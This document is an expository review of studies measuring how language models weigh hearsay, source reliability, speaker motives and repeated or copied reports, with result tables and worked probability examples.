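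Models have done much worse on the second question. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on questions of this kind, and they averaged 80.7% on other people's beliefs and 54.4% on the user's own. The team later tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. A Nature Asia press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), summarises the results. Newer models, which it defines as GPT-4o (May 2024) and later, were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user held it. When a third person held it, the models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. For older models the corresponding figures were 38.6% and 15.5%.

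The models tended to correct the user's false belief instead of acknowledging it. A model that replies "Paris is the capital of France" has answered a question the user did not ask, though many users would want that answer. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which may be why the same model can report Mary's error but not the user's. The mistake is still serious in some settings, such as when a psychiatrist describes a patient's delusion and needs software to record it as the patient's belief.

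The third-person figure is the relevant one for secondhand reports, and it is encouraging. By 2025 the newer models could nearly always say what Mary believed, whether or not she was right. But the test is easy in one respect, because the question repeats the words of the statement and a model can answer by matching them. It also tests only whether a model can identify Mary's belief, not how much that belief influences the model's own answer about France.

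### How far "someone said" moves an estimate

*Hearsay or Fact?* measures that influence directly. Each test item contains a description of a situation and a question about how likely a statement about it is. In the paper's introductory example, the ground is wet and passers-by are carrying umbrellas, which suggests that it has rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely. The experiment used similar everyday scenes that other researchers had taken from image captions. For each scene, people had written one extra sentence that made the statement more likely and one that made it less likely.

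Every model gave a probability without the extra sentence and then, in separate conversations, with it. The sentence followed "Here is something else you learned" in one version and "Someone said that" in the other. Nothing else in the prompt changed.

The main measure is the average distance that the two sentences move the estimate in the intended directions. If the model gives p₊ after the strengthening sentence and p₋ after the weakening one, this is

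s = (p₊ − p₋)/2.

A model that starts at 60%, rises to 80% and falls to 40% is scored as moving 20 points. The starting estimate cancels out of the formula, so an odd first answer cannot distort the score.

The paper covers 13 models, two of them run in two ways, for a total of 15 configurations. Two small models that ran on the researcher's own computer were tested on all 240 scenes, and the rest on 120 of them. When the prompt stated the extra sentence as something learned, the average movement was between 16.1 and 28.9 points. Rewording it as a report reduced the movement by between 2.0 and 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The two exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, where the reduction of 0.9 points could easily be chance, and Qwen3.5-4B, which moved very slightly further on hearsay.

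| Configuration | Movement when stated (points) | Reduction when reported (points) | Share lost | Moves in the wrong direction, stated → reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 15% | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% | 5.0% → 7.9% |
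| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5% | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 24% | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 11% | 14.6% → 17.3% |

Nearly all of these models move less when a claim is marked with the words "someone said that", but they still move most of the distance they would for a stated fact. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved slightly further overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but its average discount for hearsay was the same.

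The models also differed in which sentences they discounted. OLMo-2-7B discounted almost only the strengthening sentences, which raised its estimate by 14.4 points as facts and 4.7 as reports. Weakening sentences lowered it by about 26 points in both forms. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly discounted the weakening sentences, which lowered its estimate by 24.7 points as facts and 16.5 as reports. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, which was noticed only after the results were in.

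### Why some estimates move the wrong way

In all seven configurations in the table, more estimates moved in the wrong direction when the sentence was a report than when it was stated as fact. For instance, a sentence that should have lowered the model's estimate of the chance of rain would raise it. Simply giving a report less weight than a fact would be expected to make the estimate move less, not in the opposite direction.

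Some of the extra reversals could come from ordinary discounting combined with noise, and the paper does not rule this out. When the researcher asked the same question twice, Qwen3-8B's two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points, OLMo-2-7B's by 7.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 2.3. If the reported wording keeps an estimate closer to its starting point, random variation of that size will push more answers past that point.

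Noise cannot explain the most striking cases. One scene involves two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence is that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B's initial estimate was 80%. It fell to 0% when the model "learned" the players' age, but rose to 100% when "someone said" it. In another scene, a child with a backpack is supposedly running away from home. Five models gave the original statement a probability of 0% to 5% when the running away was presented as a fact, and 60% to 85% when it was presented as a report.

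Much of this is sensible. A reader who knows that she is watching college players should reject an anonymous claim that they are 10, but she can hardly reject it if the prompt says she has *learned* it. These cases also show how the small average can mislead, because a model may barely discount plausible hearsay and reject implausible hearsay almost entirely, and its average discount over many ordinary scenes would still be a few points. The rise from 80% to 100% is harder to justify, because a silly rumour that the players are children is no evidence that they are adults.

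The paper offers two explanations. The first is that people who go out of their way to say "someone said" often imply doubt, and a model that has learned this habit from human writing may treat the phrase as a sign that the claim is false. The model would then be responding to how committed the speaker seems to the claim, which is also the reading that fits the Turkish speakers' choices. The second is that the phrase shifts the subject from the claim to the fact that someone made it, so the model may reason about why anyone would say it instead of whether it is true.

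The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since it used only one reporting phrase. A comparison with "someone confirmed that" might help, because that phrase also reports a remark but does not suggest doubt.

The spread of the models' estimates also suggests that they treat hearsay as uncertain. In another part of the experiment, the models gave five estimates for each statement, with a weight for how likely each one was. For the first five configurations in the table, the estimates were 6% to 11% more spread out after a report than after the same sentence stated as a fact. The differences are tiny, less than 2 points in every case, and the two small models that ran locally did not show this pattern.

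### What would the right discount be?

It is tempting to read a loss of 14% or 21% as gullibility. Working out what it implies shows why that would be premature. Suppose that a model is certain of anything it has "learned", and that a report affects its estimate only by making the extra sentence more likely to be true. Write u for the probability that the sentence was true before anyone spoke and q for the probability afterwards. The share of the full movement that survives in the reported version is then

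(q − u)/(1 − u).

GPT-6.1 Sol kept about 79% of its movement. If the sentence was initially as likely to be true as false, q is about 89% and the report has a likelihood ratio of a little over 8, close to the ratio of 9 for an engineer who is right 90% of the time. If the sentence initially had a 20% chance of being true, the implied ratio is about 19. These figures are only illustrative, because they treat an average over many scenes as a single case.

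Being right nine times out of ten would be remarkable for an anonymous speaker reporting the width of a crack, but it seems about right for one reporting whether there is a festival down the road. How much to discount a secondhand claim depends on who "someone" is, how they would know and how surprising the claim is, and the prompts don't specify the first two.

The test material doesn't show how far the models should move either. Its writers recorded only whether each sentence should raise or lower the estimate, and nobody has asked people for probabilities under the same two wordings, so *Hearsay or Fact?* doesn't claim that the models move too far or too little. Even human answers would only give a comparison, because people readily take what follows a reporting verb as true. A firmer standard would need reports whose accuracy the experimenter knows, from speakers whose track record the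 model can see.

The baseline is also a problem, because "Here is something else you learned" itself signals that the sentence is true, and few documents introduce their claims that way. The more usual comparison is between "the engineer said the crack was 11 millimetres wide" and the bare sentence "the crack was 11 millimetres wide". A model might treat a bare sentence with more caution than something it has supposedly learned. If so, these figures overstate the effect of adding an attribution to ordinary text.

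### When the reported claim is false

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested plain statements alongside other wordings, using claims with a clear right answer. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "the capital of France is London", and expressed every falsehood in 19 ways. Some wordings were attributions, including "According to the World Factbook", "My brother believes" and "I've heard that". Others changed the certainty, grammar or tone.

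After each sentence the model answered two questions, one on whether Paris is the capital of France and one on whether London is. The researchers counted the model as following the prompt only if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and as relying on memory only if it did the reverse. Asking both questions guards against models that tend to answer "no" regardless of the question. The researchers' measure is C/(C + M), where C is the number of cases in which the model followed the prompt and M is the number in which it relied on memory. For each model they used only facts that it had answered correctly beforehand. They tested 18 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters and dropped two that had answered too few of the facts correctly.

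The researchers ranked the 19 wordings for each model and looked for ones whose average rank was unusually high or low. Appeals to authority, formal language, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", and sentences that address the model as a small child were more persuasive than average. Belief reports such as "My brother believes" and weak claims with "might" were less persuasive. "I've heard that" was in neither group.

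That last result fits with the modest effect of "someone said that". An anonymous hearsay phrase alone seems to do little to make these models more careful. "My brother believes" does more, but unlike "I've heard that", it attributes the claim to a particular person with no obvious expertise, and it uses "believes", which expresses less commitment than "knows". The experiment does not show which of these differences made the models more careful.

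Not every high score is a failure. One of the persuasive wordings was "Suppose London is the capital of France", and a model that then answers "yes" to London may only be answering within the supposition. In the Gemma and Llama families, larger models followed the false claims less often, while the chat versions of Qwen3 followed them at a high and fairly steady rate regardless of size.

All the claims were false and the models could already answer correctly without them, so the best strategy was to ignore every claim, whatever its source. A model that did so would appear fully resistant to hearsay but would be useless for reading a news report about something that happened after its training. The comparison between wordings is therefore more informative than the overall rates. It shows that an attribution can make models less accurate. "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France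 is London" is a false secondhand report, since the Factbook lists Paris. The models could not check the Factbook, and naming it made them more likely to accept the claim.

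## Do models weigh who said something, or how often it is said?

A model can reasonably trust the World Factbook, as long as it trusts worse sources less. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tests whether models trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones, using 132 real news outlets. The researchers chose equal numbers of popular, moderately popular and obscure outlets, and half of each group had high reliability scores.

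They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as how many pupils Haiti had per teacher in 1984. Then they told it that one of the outlets had given a particular answer, and asked again. They made up the outlet's answer by multiplying the true figure by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. If the true figure was 40, one trial might attribute 20 to a respected newspaper and another might attribute 120 to a fringe site. The reliability scores combined several published ratings, which largely agree with one another.

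### Reliable outlets and popular ones

If the model first answers P₁ and then P₂, the size of its update is |P₁ − P₂|. *Source discernment* is the rank correlation between update size and the outlet's reliability. A score of 1 means that updates always grow with reliability, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. In a survey of 299 American users, most agreed that a model should update more for a more reliable source.

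Across about 670,000 trials, the 13 models scored between 0.019 (Qwen2.5-14B) and 0.06 (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). Mixing different questions could lower these correlations, since an update to a country's population is usually far larger than an update to a percentage. But the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same multiplier. The more reliable outlet moved the model further in 51% or 52% of pairs, when chance would give 50%.

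Popularity correlated with the size of updates about twice as strongly as reliability did, with rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Both are tiny, corresponding to about 0.5% and 0.1% of the variation in update ranks. The researchers suspect that models learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

The prompt's hearsay-like wording doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini did about as poorly with the two wordings that presented the answer as coming from a web search.

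Newer and larger models did no better on source discernment. GPT-5, the newest of the 13, scored 0.032, below the older GPT-4o. But GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 0.22, on *truth discernment*, which replaces the outlet's reliability with how much closer the outlet's figure is to the truth than the model's first answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.25, so it tended to change its answer more for claims that led away from the truth than for claims that led toward it.

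The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge a claim, while judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply. Another possibility is that a model relies little on a source when it can already answer the question. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time when the outlet contradicted it, and across all models the answer stayed the same in about 48% of trials. If no outlet would have changed a model's answer, the trial can't show how the model ranks outlets.

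The models can judge outlets' reliability to some extent. When the researchers told them to rate an outlet's reliability before answering again, their ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41, and source discernment rose to 0.089. Measured against the models' own ratings, discernment was 0.46. The researchers treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings. That seems too strict, because an update also depends on the question and on how far the outlet's figure is from the model's first answer. Models seem to use a rating once they have written it down, although the rating is often wrong, and to give reliability little weight when nobody asks about it.

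### Speakers with something to gain

By contrast, an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found that leading models discount self-interested advice much as people do.

In their main experiment, someone recommends a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. The speaker is one of four people, who range from a stranger to someone very close to the listener, and stands to receive one of four payments for the recommendation. The researchers compared the models' answers with a formula for how a rational listener would respond. The formula assumes that the speaker chooses what to say by weighing

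λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's own gain),

where λ is 1 for a perfectly unselfish speaker and 0 for a perfectly selfish one. The listener then works backwards. A salesman who would recommend the product whether or not it was any good gives the listener no evidence.

Each model rated how trustworthy the speakers were, how attractive the payments were and how good the product seemed after each recommendation. The researchers put the first two sets of ratings into the formula to predict the third. The predictions and the actual product ratings had a correlation of 0.911 for GPT-4o and 0.845 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models' product ratings also correlated at 0.94 with those of human participants. Three small models did worse, at 0.29 to 0.61, and so did models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.705 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.326.

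GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighed the source carefully in Wu and colleagues' study but almost ignored it in the other, so the difference probably comes from the tests. Wu and colleagues told the models how close the speaker was to the listener and how much money was at stake, whereas the other study gave only an outlet's name and left the model to recall its reputation. Wu and colleagues also asked about all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which made the differences hard to miss. The models in their study had no earlier opinion of the product to maintain, and each was judged against its own rating of the speaker rather than an outside rating that it might never have learned.

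In a further experiment, the same team gave three models the transcripts of 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and asked about each one in a separate conversation. The team again compared each model's answers with that model's own ratings, but the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19, so the choice of comparison can't be the whole explanation. Part of the fall may have occurred because every speaker was paid to advertise, which leaves less variation in motive for a model to track. Still, adding one sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in every case, to as much as 0.31. The models apparently could take motives into account but often didn't until the prompt mentioned them.

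### One document or two

Models are also better at ignoring an untrustworthy source when they can see a reliable one beside it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites. In one task, the only document that answered the question was an untrustworthy one, such as fan fiction that mentioned an agency's budget. They instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if they had nothing better. Every model had an error rate above 35%, and most repeated the worst sources' figures nearly every time. In a second task, the models also had a reliable document with a slightly different figure, and they did far better.

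All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly. They seem to use this ability when documents contradict each other, but not when they are given only one. This is a problem for web research, because a false claim is often most dangerous when it appears on only one page. Larger models within a family were not consistently better at these tasks, but models that reasoned at length were.

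Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with claims a model can check itself. In their logic problems, models correctly judged a proposed answer invalid but still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence.

They also found that trust in the source is not the only influence on a model, which is more easily persuaded of an answer it already found likely. In Kawada and Kellis's formula, the model raises its prior odds to a power w before updating on the report. A reader using Bayes' rule would have w = 1. In arithmetic problems w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own first estimate too little weight. With w = 0.5, prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, so the bridge engineer's report, which takes a reader from 10% to 50%, would take a model to 75%. The models gave their own estimates even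 less weight when the figure came from a tool, such as a calculator, than when a user stated it.

### When a weak source repeats itself

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested what happens when a source repeats a claim. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about a fictional person, building or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as where a company had its headquarters, and the model had to choose. The researchers recorded the probability of each choice without sources, then labelled each table with an invented source and measured the change. They presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour a particular position.

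The models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, much as many people would. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, which fits the weight given to popularity in the experiment with real outlets. They also preferred a table with any source, even an anonymous social media account, to one labelled "No source available".

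Then the researchers set one government table against social media in three ways:

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, the models still preferred the government's. Adding a second user made little difference whether or not the table was repeated, so the models were responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of people making the claim.

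Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore tried further training on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They trained a copy that saw one table twice to match the probabilities the frozen original gave when each table appeared once. A second part of the training, with a fifth of the weight, kept the copy's answers to unrepeated pairs close to the original's.

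They trained the model on newspapers and private individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media, with a prompt that told it to consider credibility. When the claim competing with the government's had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the competing claim came from a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

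This is a good remedy for copies, but it may also suppress real corroboration. After training, the model responded to two users with separate tables more as it did to two users named above a single table, an arrangement the original models had largely ignored. The change is an improvement if the second user copied the first, but it discards evidence if the second user investigated independently.

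### Paraphrases against separate documents

Software can easily remove exact copies but has more trouble with paraphrases. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 passages from the web. The models saw no source names or dates. After a model answered, Naphade added up to ten passages supporting the opposite answer, which were either different documents or rewordings of a single one.

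| Model | Changed its answer, separate documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases | Passages needed, separate documents | Passages needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Flash ("Gemini-2.5-FL") | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

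The last two columns are averages over the cases in which the model changed its answer. Separate documents were more persuasive than paraphrases when there were only one or two passages, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number of passages grew.

A model with no source names can't be sure that two similar passages share an origin. That uncertainty would lead it to treat paraphrases as roughly equal to separate documents, so it is odd that the paraphrases were more persuasive. The material may partly explain this. Three quarters of the web passages were labeled as weak evidence in the dataset, and the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, were perhaps clearer than the originals. The questions also had fewer than five passages on each side on average, so the separate documents may have run out before the paraphrases did. The results are strong evidence that repetition persuades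 these models, and weaker evidence that it persuades them more than independent support does.

Models again did better when they started with two passages that disagreed. They needed more evidence to change their answers, and paraphrases lost some of their advantage, although paraphrases stayed ahead in some of the smaller models. Asking a model what had influenced it was not much use, since Llama-3.1-70B correctly named the passage that mattered most to its answer only 26% of the time.

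### Three reports from one source

Unlike the experiments above, the one in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) has a correct answer for how much a second report should influence a model. It covers the cases between a pure copy and a fully independent report.

In the bridge example, their set-up would have two engineers who each decide whether the crack is wide. Each engineer has three clerks who write down the verdict. An engineer is right with probability a, and each clerk independently reverses the verdict with probability e. The model is given the six clerks' reports. The researchers chose a and e so that any single report was right 65% of the time, and varied only δ, the correlation in correctness between two reports of the same engineer's verdict.

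At δ = 0 the engineers are never wrong and the clerks make all the errors, so the reports are independent. At δ = 1 the clerks are perfect and all the errors are the engineers', so the second and third reports are worthless. In between, each extra report adds something. At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. The probability that all three clerks write "wide" is

- 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387 if the crack is wide, and
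- 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135 if it isn't.

The three reports together have a likelihood ratio of about 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and raising that to the power 1.702 gives 2.87, so the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.702 independent ones.

| δ | Engineer is right | Clerk reverses the verdict | Worth of three agreeing reports | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from 50% |
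|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.000 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.9 | 65% |

The formula for correlated numerical estimates gives 1.875 and 1.364 in the middle rows, values slightly too high for yes-or-no reports.

The prompt gave the models all of this information, including a, e, δ and the source of every report, and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 2,974 and 2,975 of 2,976 cases, respectively. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one report with a copy or paraphrase of an earlier one and labelled its origin. Neither model gave it extra weight, and the wording made practically no difference.

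Two cheaper models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level. At δ = 1, it counted three agreeing reports as 2.914, when the correct count is 1. GPT-6 Luna mostly undercounted, and about half of its answers repeated the starting probability from the prompt.

### Why counting each source once can backfire

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed it in every case, but at δ = 0 their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points.

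The instruction to keep one report from each engineer discards good evidence. Suppose the reports are independent (δ = 0), the starting probability is 50% and all six reports read "wide". The right answer is 97.6%, but following the instruction gives only 77.5%. If each engineer's first clerk writes "not wide" and the other two write "wide", the right answer is 77.5%, but keeping only the first report gives 22.5%. The error shrinks as δ rises and disappears at δ = 1, where the later reports are copies. Taking the majority verdict from each engineer would produce less than half as much error at δ = 0.

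The same instruction raised squared error for Haiku, which overcounts, by 0.030 at δ = 0 and lowered it by 0.030 at δ = 1. Luna's squared error fell by 0.014 at δ = 0 because the instruction moved its answers away from the starting probability, even though it hardly ever gave the answer the rule called for.

A gentler note did almost no harm to any of the four models. It told them that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. But it also helped Haiku less at δ = 1, lowering the squared error by only 0.003. Anyone who adds such an instruction to a research tool should therefore test it on the model they use and on material with a realistic share of copies.

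### Stronger models, or more reasoning?

Schuster and colleagues tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, and so did Shao and colleagues. In Schuster's experiment, both models switched sides when a table appeared twice. In Shao's, they treated three agreeing reports as worth 3.4 and 5.5 at δ = 1, although they were told in the prompt that the extra reports added nothing. Opus and Sol did not make this mistake, so double counting is not inevitable in language models.

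The reason for the difference is less clear. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, though only at a low setting, while the other models had reasoning switched off or lacked it. Haiku could still write out some working. When the researchers told it to show none, the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact answer fell from 375 to 75 out of 998, though they ran the two versions at different times. But more reasoning doesn't always help with sources. The reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested were worse at tracking a speaker's motives, and asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step made both more willing to follow another player's answer. Reasoning seems most useful when the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the answer.

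Web pages don't come with a value of δ. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of numbers, Opus and Sol still gave agreeing reports less weight as dependence rose. At δ = 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports about 9% too much weight, a modest error given that it had to guess δ. But the prompt still identified which reports shared a source, and every source was equally reliable. The experiment with real news outlets included no model later than GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether Opus or Sol would trust a reliable newspaper more than an unreliable one.

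## Do models use the provenance they can identify?

On the web, a model has to work out where reports came from and then take that into account in its answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured these two abilities separately in 13 models, using 500 invented scenarios.

In one scenario, someone wants to know whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer reported the upper cabinet and another the lower. The prompt also includes each observer's track record: one was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which observer had the better track record and, in a separate conversation, which cabinet the evidence supported. Then they swapped the two track records, changed nothing else, and asked again.

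The effect of the swap is the share of answers that favour the second observer's cabinet when she has the better track record, minus the share when she has the worse one. It is 100 points if every answer follows the better observer and 0 if the swap makes no difference. These are results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Correctly named the better observer | Effect of the swap (points) |
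|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models could nearly always say who was more reliable, but that ability barely predicts whether they used this information. Qwen3.5-27B's effect stayed at 0.7 points when the researchers counted only the scenarios in which it had named the better observer both times.

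The paper doesn't define a correct choice of cabinet. But an observer who is right on four of eight two-way questions has done no better than chance, so a reader with no other reason to prefer either cabinet should follow the more accurate observer. Some models may have had such a reason, because each scenario also includes a trusted record from earlier in the day. A forced choice also hides changes in confidence. A model that went from 90% to 60% sure of the upper cabinet would score 0, even though it had used the track records.

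The identification scores are also slightly inflated. Grok 4.3 always recognised when both observers had the same track record, but Qwen3.5-27B never did.

### A second relay or a second origin?

Zhang and colleagues also built up the evidence for a claim in steps. At the start, one relay passes on an observer's record. Next, the same relay repeats it. Then a second relay passes on the same record. Finally, the second relay instead passes on a different observer's record that supports the same answer. The relays are always accurate, so only the final change adds evidence.

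| Model | Same relay repeats the report | Second relay, same origin | Second relay, separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

Each figure is the percentage-point increase from the previous step in the share of answers supporting the claim. Qwen3.5-27B, which ignored the observers' track records, responded strongly to a second origin but hardly at all to a second relay. A model can therefore use one fact about its sources while ignoring another that it identifies equally well.

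Opus 4.7 did worse here. The two steps that added no evidence moved it by 27 points in total, as much as the separate origin did. GPT-6 Sol became 23 points *less* likely to support a claim when the same relay repeated it, even though repetition isn't evidence against a claim.

Models seem to do better here than in the tests where repeating a table overturned their preference for a government source. One likely reason is that the prompts here state which record each message passes on. Kawada and Kellis also found that most models discount exact repetitions more than the formula for single messages predicts, so models are at least somewhat sensitive to copying.

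The effect of a separate origin also depends on what else is in the prompt. In another part of the experiment, both observers had equally good or equally poor track records. Whether the records were good or poor changed GPT-6 Sol's choice by 94.3 points, while separate origins changed it by only 0.7. The model seems to have decided almost entirely on track record, so the number of origins could have little effect.

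### Restating the facts and adding a rule

If a model has the relevant facts but doesn't use them, a reminder might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models by adding text just before the final question. One version restated the facts about each source in a paragraph, and another arranged them in a ledger. A third combined the ledger with a rule to consider track records, the quality of the evidence, independence and timing, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support. Another version added irrelevant text about as long as the ledger, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

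| Effect of swapping track records (points) | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, and the rule helped much more. Arranging the facts in a ledger made no clear difference to how the models used track records. Shao and colleagues similarly found that grouping reports under a heading for each source lowered the average squared error by less than 0.002.

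However, the restatement reduced the effect of a separate origin from 59.4 to 44.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 28.6 to 14.8 in Qwen3.6-27B, perhaps because the models were giving more weight to track records. With the rule, the effect rose to 73.4 and 44.8 points, respectively. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, ignored track records whatever the researchers added, but the rule made it respond more to separate origins.

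The two larger models could evidently use the track records all along. The rule supplied the information that the records mattered, so part of the improvement comes from following an instruction. That may be good enough in practice, but whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which facts about the sources are important.

### When the prompt says that reports are copies

The same gap appears with published medical research. In one test from *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a model judges whether the drug erenumab reduces migraines. It first reads the main report of a clinical trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which papers came from the same trial, but when it combined the evidence in a separate task, it gave the second STRIVE paper too much weight. A later analysis can add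 results for a subgroup, for example, but it can't show that the drug also works in a new set of patients.

Copies are also common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English-language news articles and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies would have fallen outside the sample.

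They then showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. In one version, they included a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
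| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it but overcorrected. It had accepted 64% of the claims on the strength of one report. Three reprints of one story provide as much evidence as one report, so the note should have returned its acceptance rate to about 64%, but it accepted none. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim itself. Nothing in the prompts could show that the claims were false, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

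### Five pages and one guess

*LaunderBench* tests whether models use provenance when they answer ordinary research questions. It tests for *citation laundering*, which is presenting a weakly sourced claim as established because many pages with the same origin repeat it.

In one scenario, a user asks for the melting point of Karneth bronze, an invented alloy, and how well established the figure is. The model receives five search results, each marked with the other results it cites. A metals encyclopedia gives the melting point as 924 °C and calls the figure well established. An alloy reference site, a foundry news site and a materials fact sheet give the same figure with similar confidence. All four cite only the fifth result, a blog by someone who melts scrap metal in a garage. The blogger never got a clean thermometer reading and admits having no data, writing "my gut says it might be around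 924 °C".

GPT-4o-mini had all five pages, including the blogger's admission, but replied that the figure was well established and "widely documented across multiple sources". A good answer would have given the figure and added that it rests on one person's hunch. The hunch might be right, but the four pages that state the figure confidently only repeat it, so they give no further reason to believe it.

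A model could avoid this mistake by doubting everything, so most scenarios have a matched control. The control for Karneth bronze contains the same claim but supports it with independent records, including a laboratory's measurement and an entry in an alloy registry, so the model should say that the figure is established.

Claude Opus wrote 100 scenarios with a weak origin and 96 controls. GPT-5.5 checked that it had no prior knowledge of the claims and that the origins were weak. In some scenarios every page cites the origin directly, as in the bronze example. In others the pages form a single chain, or two chains that look separate but lead back to the same origin. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. On a sample of 72 answers, its judgements always matched the majority of five human readers.

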